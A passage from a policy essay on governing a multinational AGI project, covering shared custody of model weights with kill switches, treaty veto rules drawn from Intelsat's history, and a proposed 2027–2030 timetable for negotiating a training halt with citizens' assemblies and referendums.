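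This protects the weights only while they are stored. The project has to unlock the model to run it, and half of the chips running it would be in the US. If the US seized those data centres while the model was running, it would not need the other countries' points. The kill switches would have to guard against this, and MacAskill concedes that the US plausibly wouldn't accept them. He also mentions a milder version, in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. The other founders could then shrink the project but not stop the American part.

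Custody among nine allies would also give most of the world no power to refuse. The same mathematics could be used to include others. If four regional organisations received a point each and the threshold rose to ten out of thirteen, the nine founders could not unlock the weights alone, and the four organisations together could block them. The US would surely resist this even more strongly, but the founders would then need "later consent" to unlock the weights.

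Somebody must also have the right to say no on behalf of everyone else, and the treaty has to specify what counts as a no. Intelsat's treaty did not do this clearly. Its members could set up regional satellite systems after the Assembly of Parties had considered whether these would harm the organisation. A letter in US State Department records describes a dispute over what would happen if a proposal won support but fell short of two-thirds. On one reading, the Assembly would have made no finding, while the US and other important delegations thought it would have found against the proposal. The dispute mattered less than it might have because the finding was only a recommendation and, as Washburn explains, carried no sanctions.

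An AGI treaty would need a better rule. It could name the UN General Assembly, or a set of national parliaments and referendums, and require the project to stop at its current level of capability unless they voted to let it continue. A missed deadline or a tied vote would count as a refusal. Stopping in place also matters because voters might not dare to refuse if refusing meant a return to the race.

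### A schedule to the end of 2028

The halt is the better candidate for an early start because its council would gain less power to resist a later vote. The following schedule, which no government has proposed, shows how the steps could be timed if talks began in January 2027.

| Date | Step | Who takes part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2027 | The US and China open talks on a halt, and organizers launch a consultation through AI models | Two governments, then AI users |
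| May 2027 | Organizers present the results at the UN's Global Dialogue in New York | Most of the world's governments |
| June to December 2027 | A global citizens' assembly reviews the draft treaty | About 100 people chosen by lot |
| February 2028 | Governments sign and apply the treaty provisionally, as far as their laws allow | The governments that sign |
| By September 2028 | Congress makes the limits binding on American companies | Americans, through both houses |
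| End of 2028 | The two-year deadline | |
| February 2030 | The treaty expires, with training limits kept for one more year, unless 60 countries including the US and China have approved it | Parliaments, and voters where a country holds a referendum |

The schedule for the citizens' part is realistic. Anthropic's interviews took a week, so four months should be enough for a larger round if the companies cooperate. The food assembly took six months from lottery to last session. Countries with referendum laws have usually taken three to fifteen months to vote on a treaty, and the schedule gives them two years. The publics of countries whose governments allow it would then give their consent before the five-year deadline.

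The thirteen months for drafting are the weakest part of the plan. Of the nine treaties compared earlier, only the UN Charter had a faster start. Intelsat took two years, and at that pace a halt would be ready for signature in January 2029, just too late. Provisional application saves the months between signature and entry into force, but negotiating the text usually takes longer. If Congress were ready to vote quickly, negotiators could use some of the saved time, but hardly more than a few months, because Americans elect a new Congress on 7 November 2028 and Trump leaves office on 20 January 2029. His successor could end provisional application by giving notice.

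Organizers can begin the consultation or the assembly without waiting for Washington and Beijing, since these need money and a draft text but no treaty. MacAskill no longer plans to pursue his research on an international project, but he still sees a reason to prepare, because some event could suddenly change what politicians are willing to do. If that happened in mid-2028, governments would have no time to consult anyone about a new text, but they could adopt one that its drafters had already revised after a citizens' assembly criticized it.
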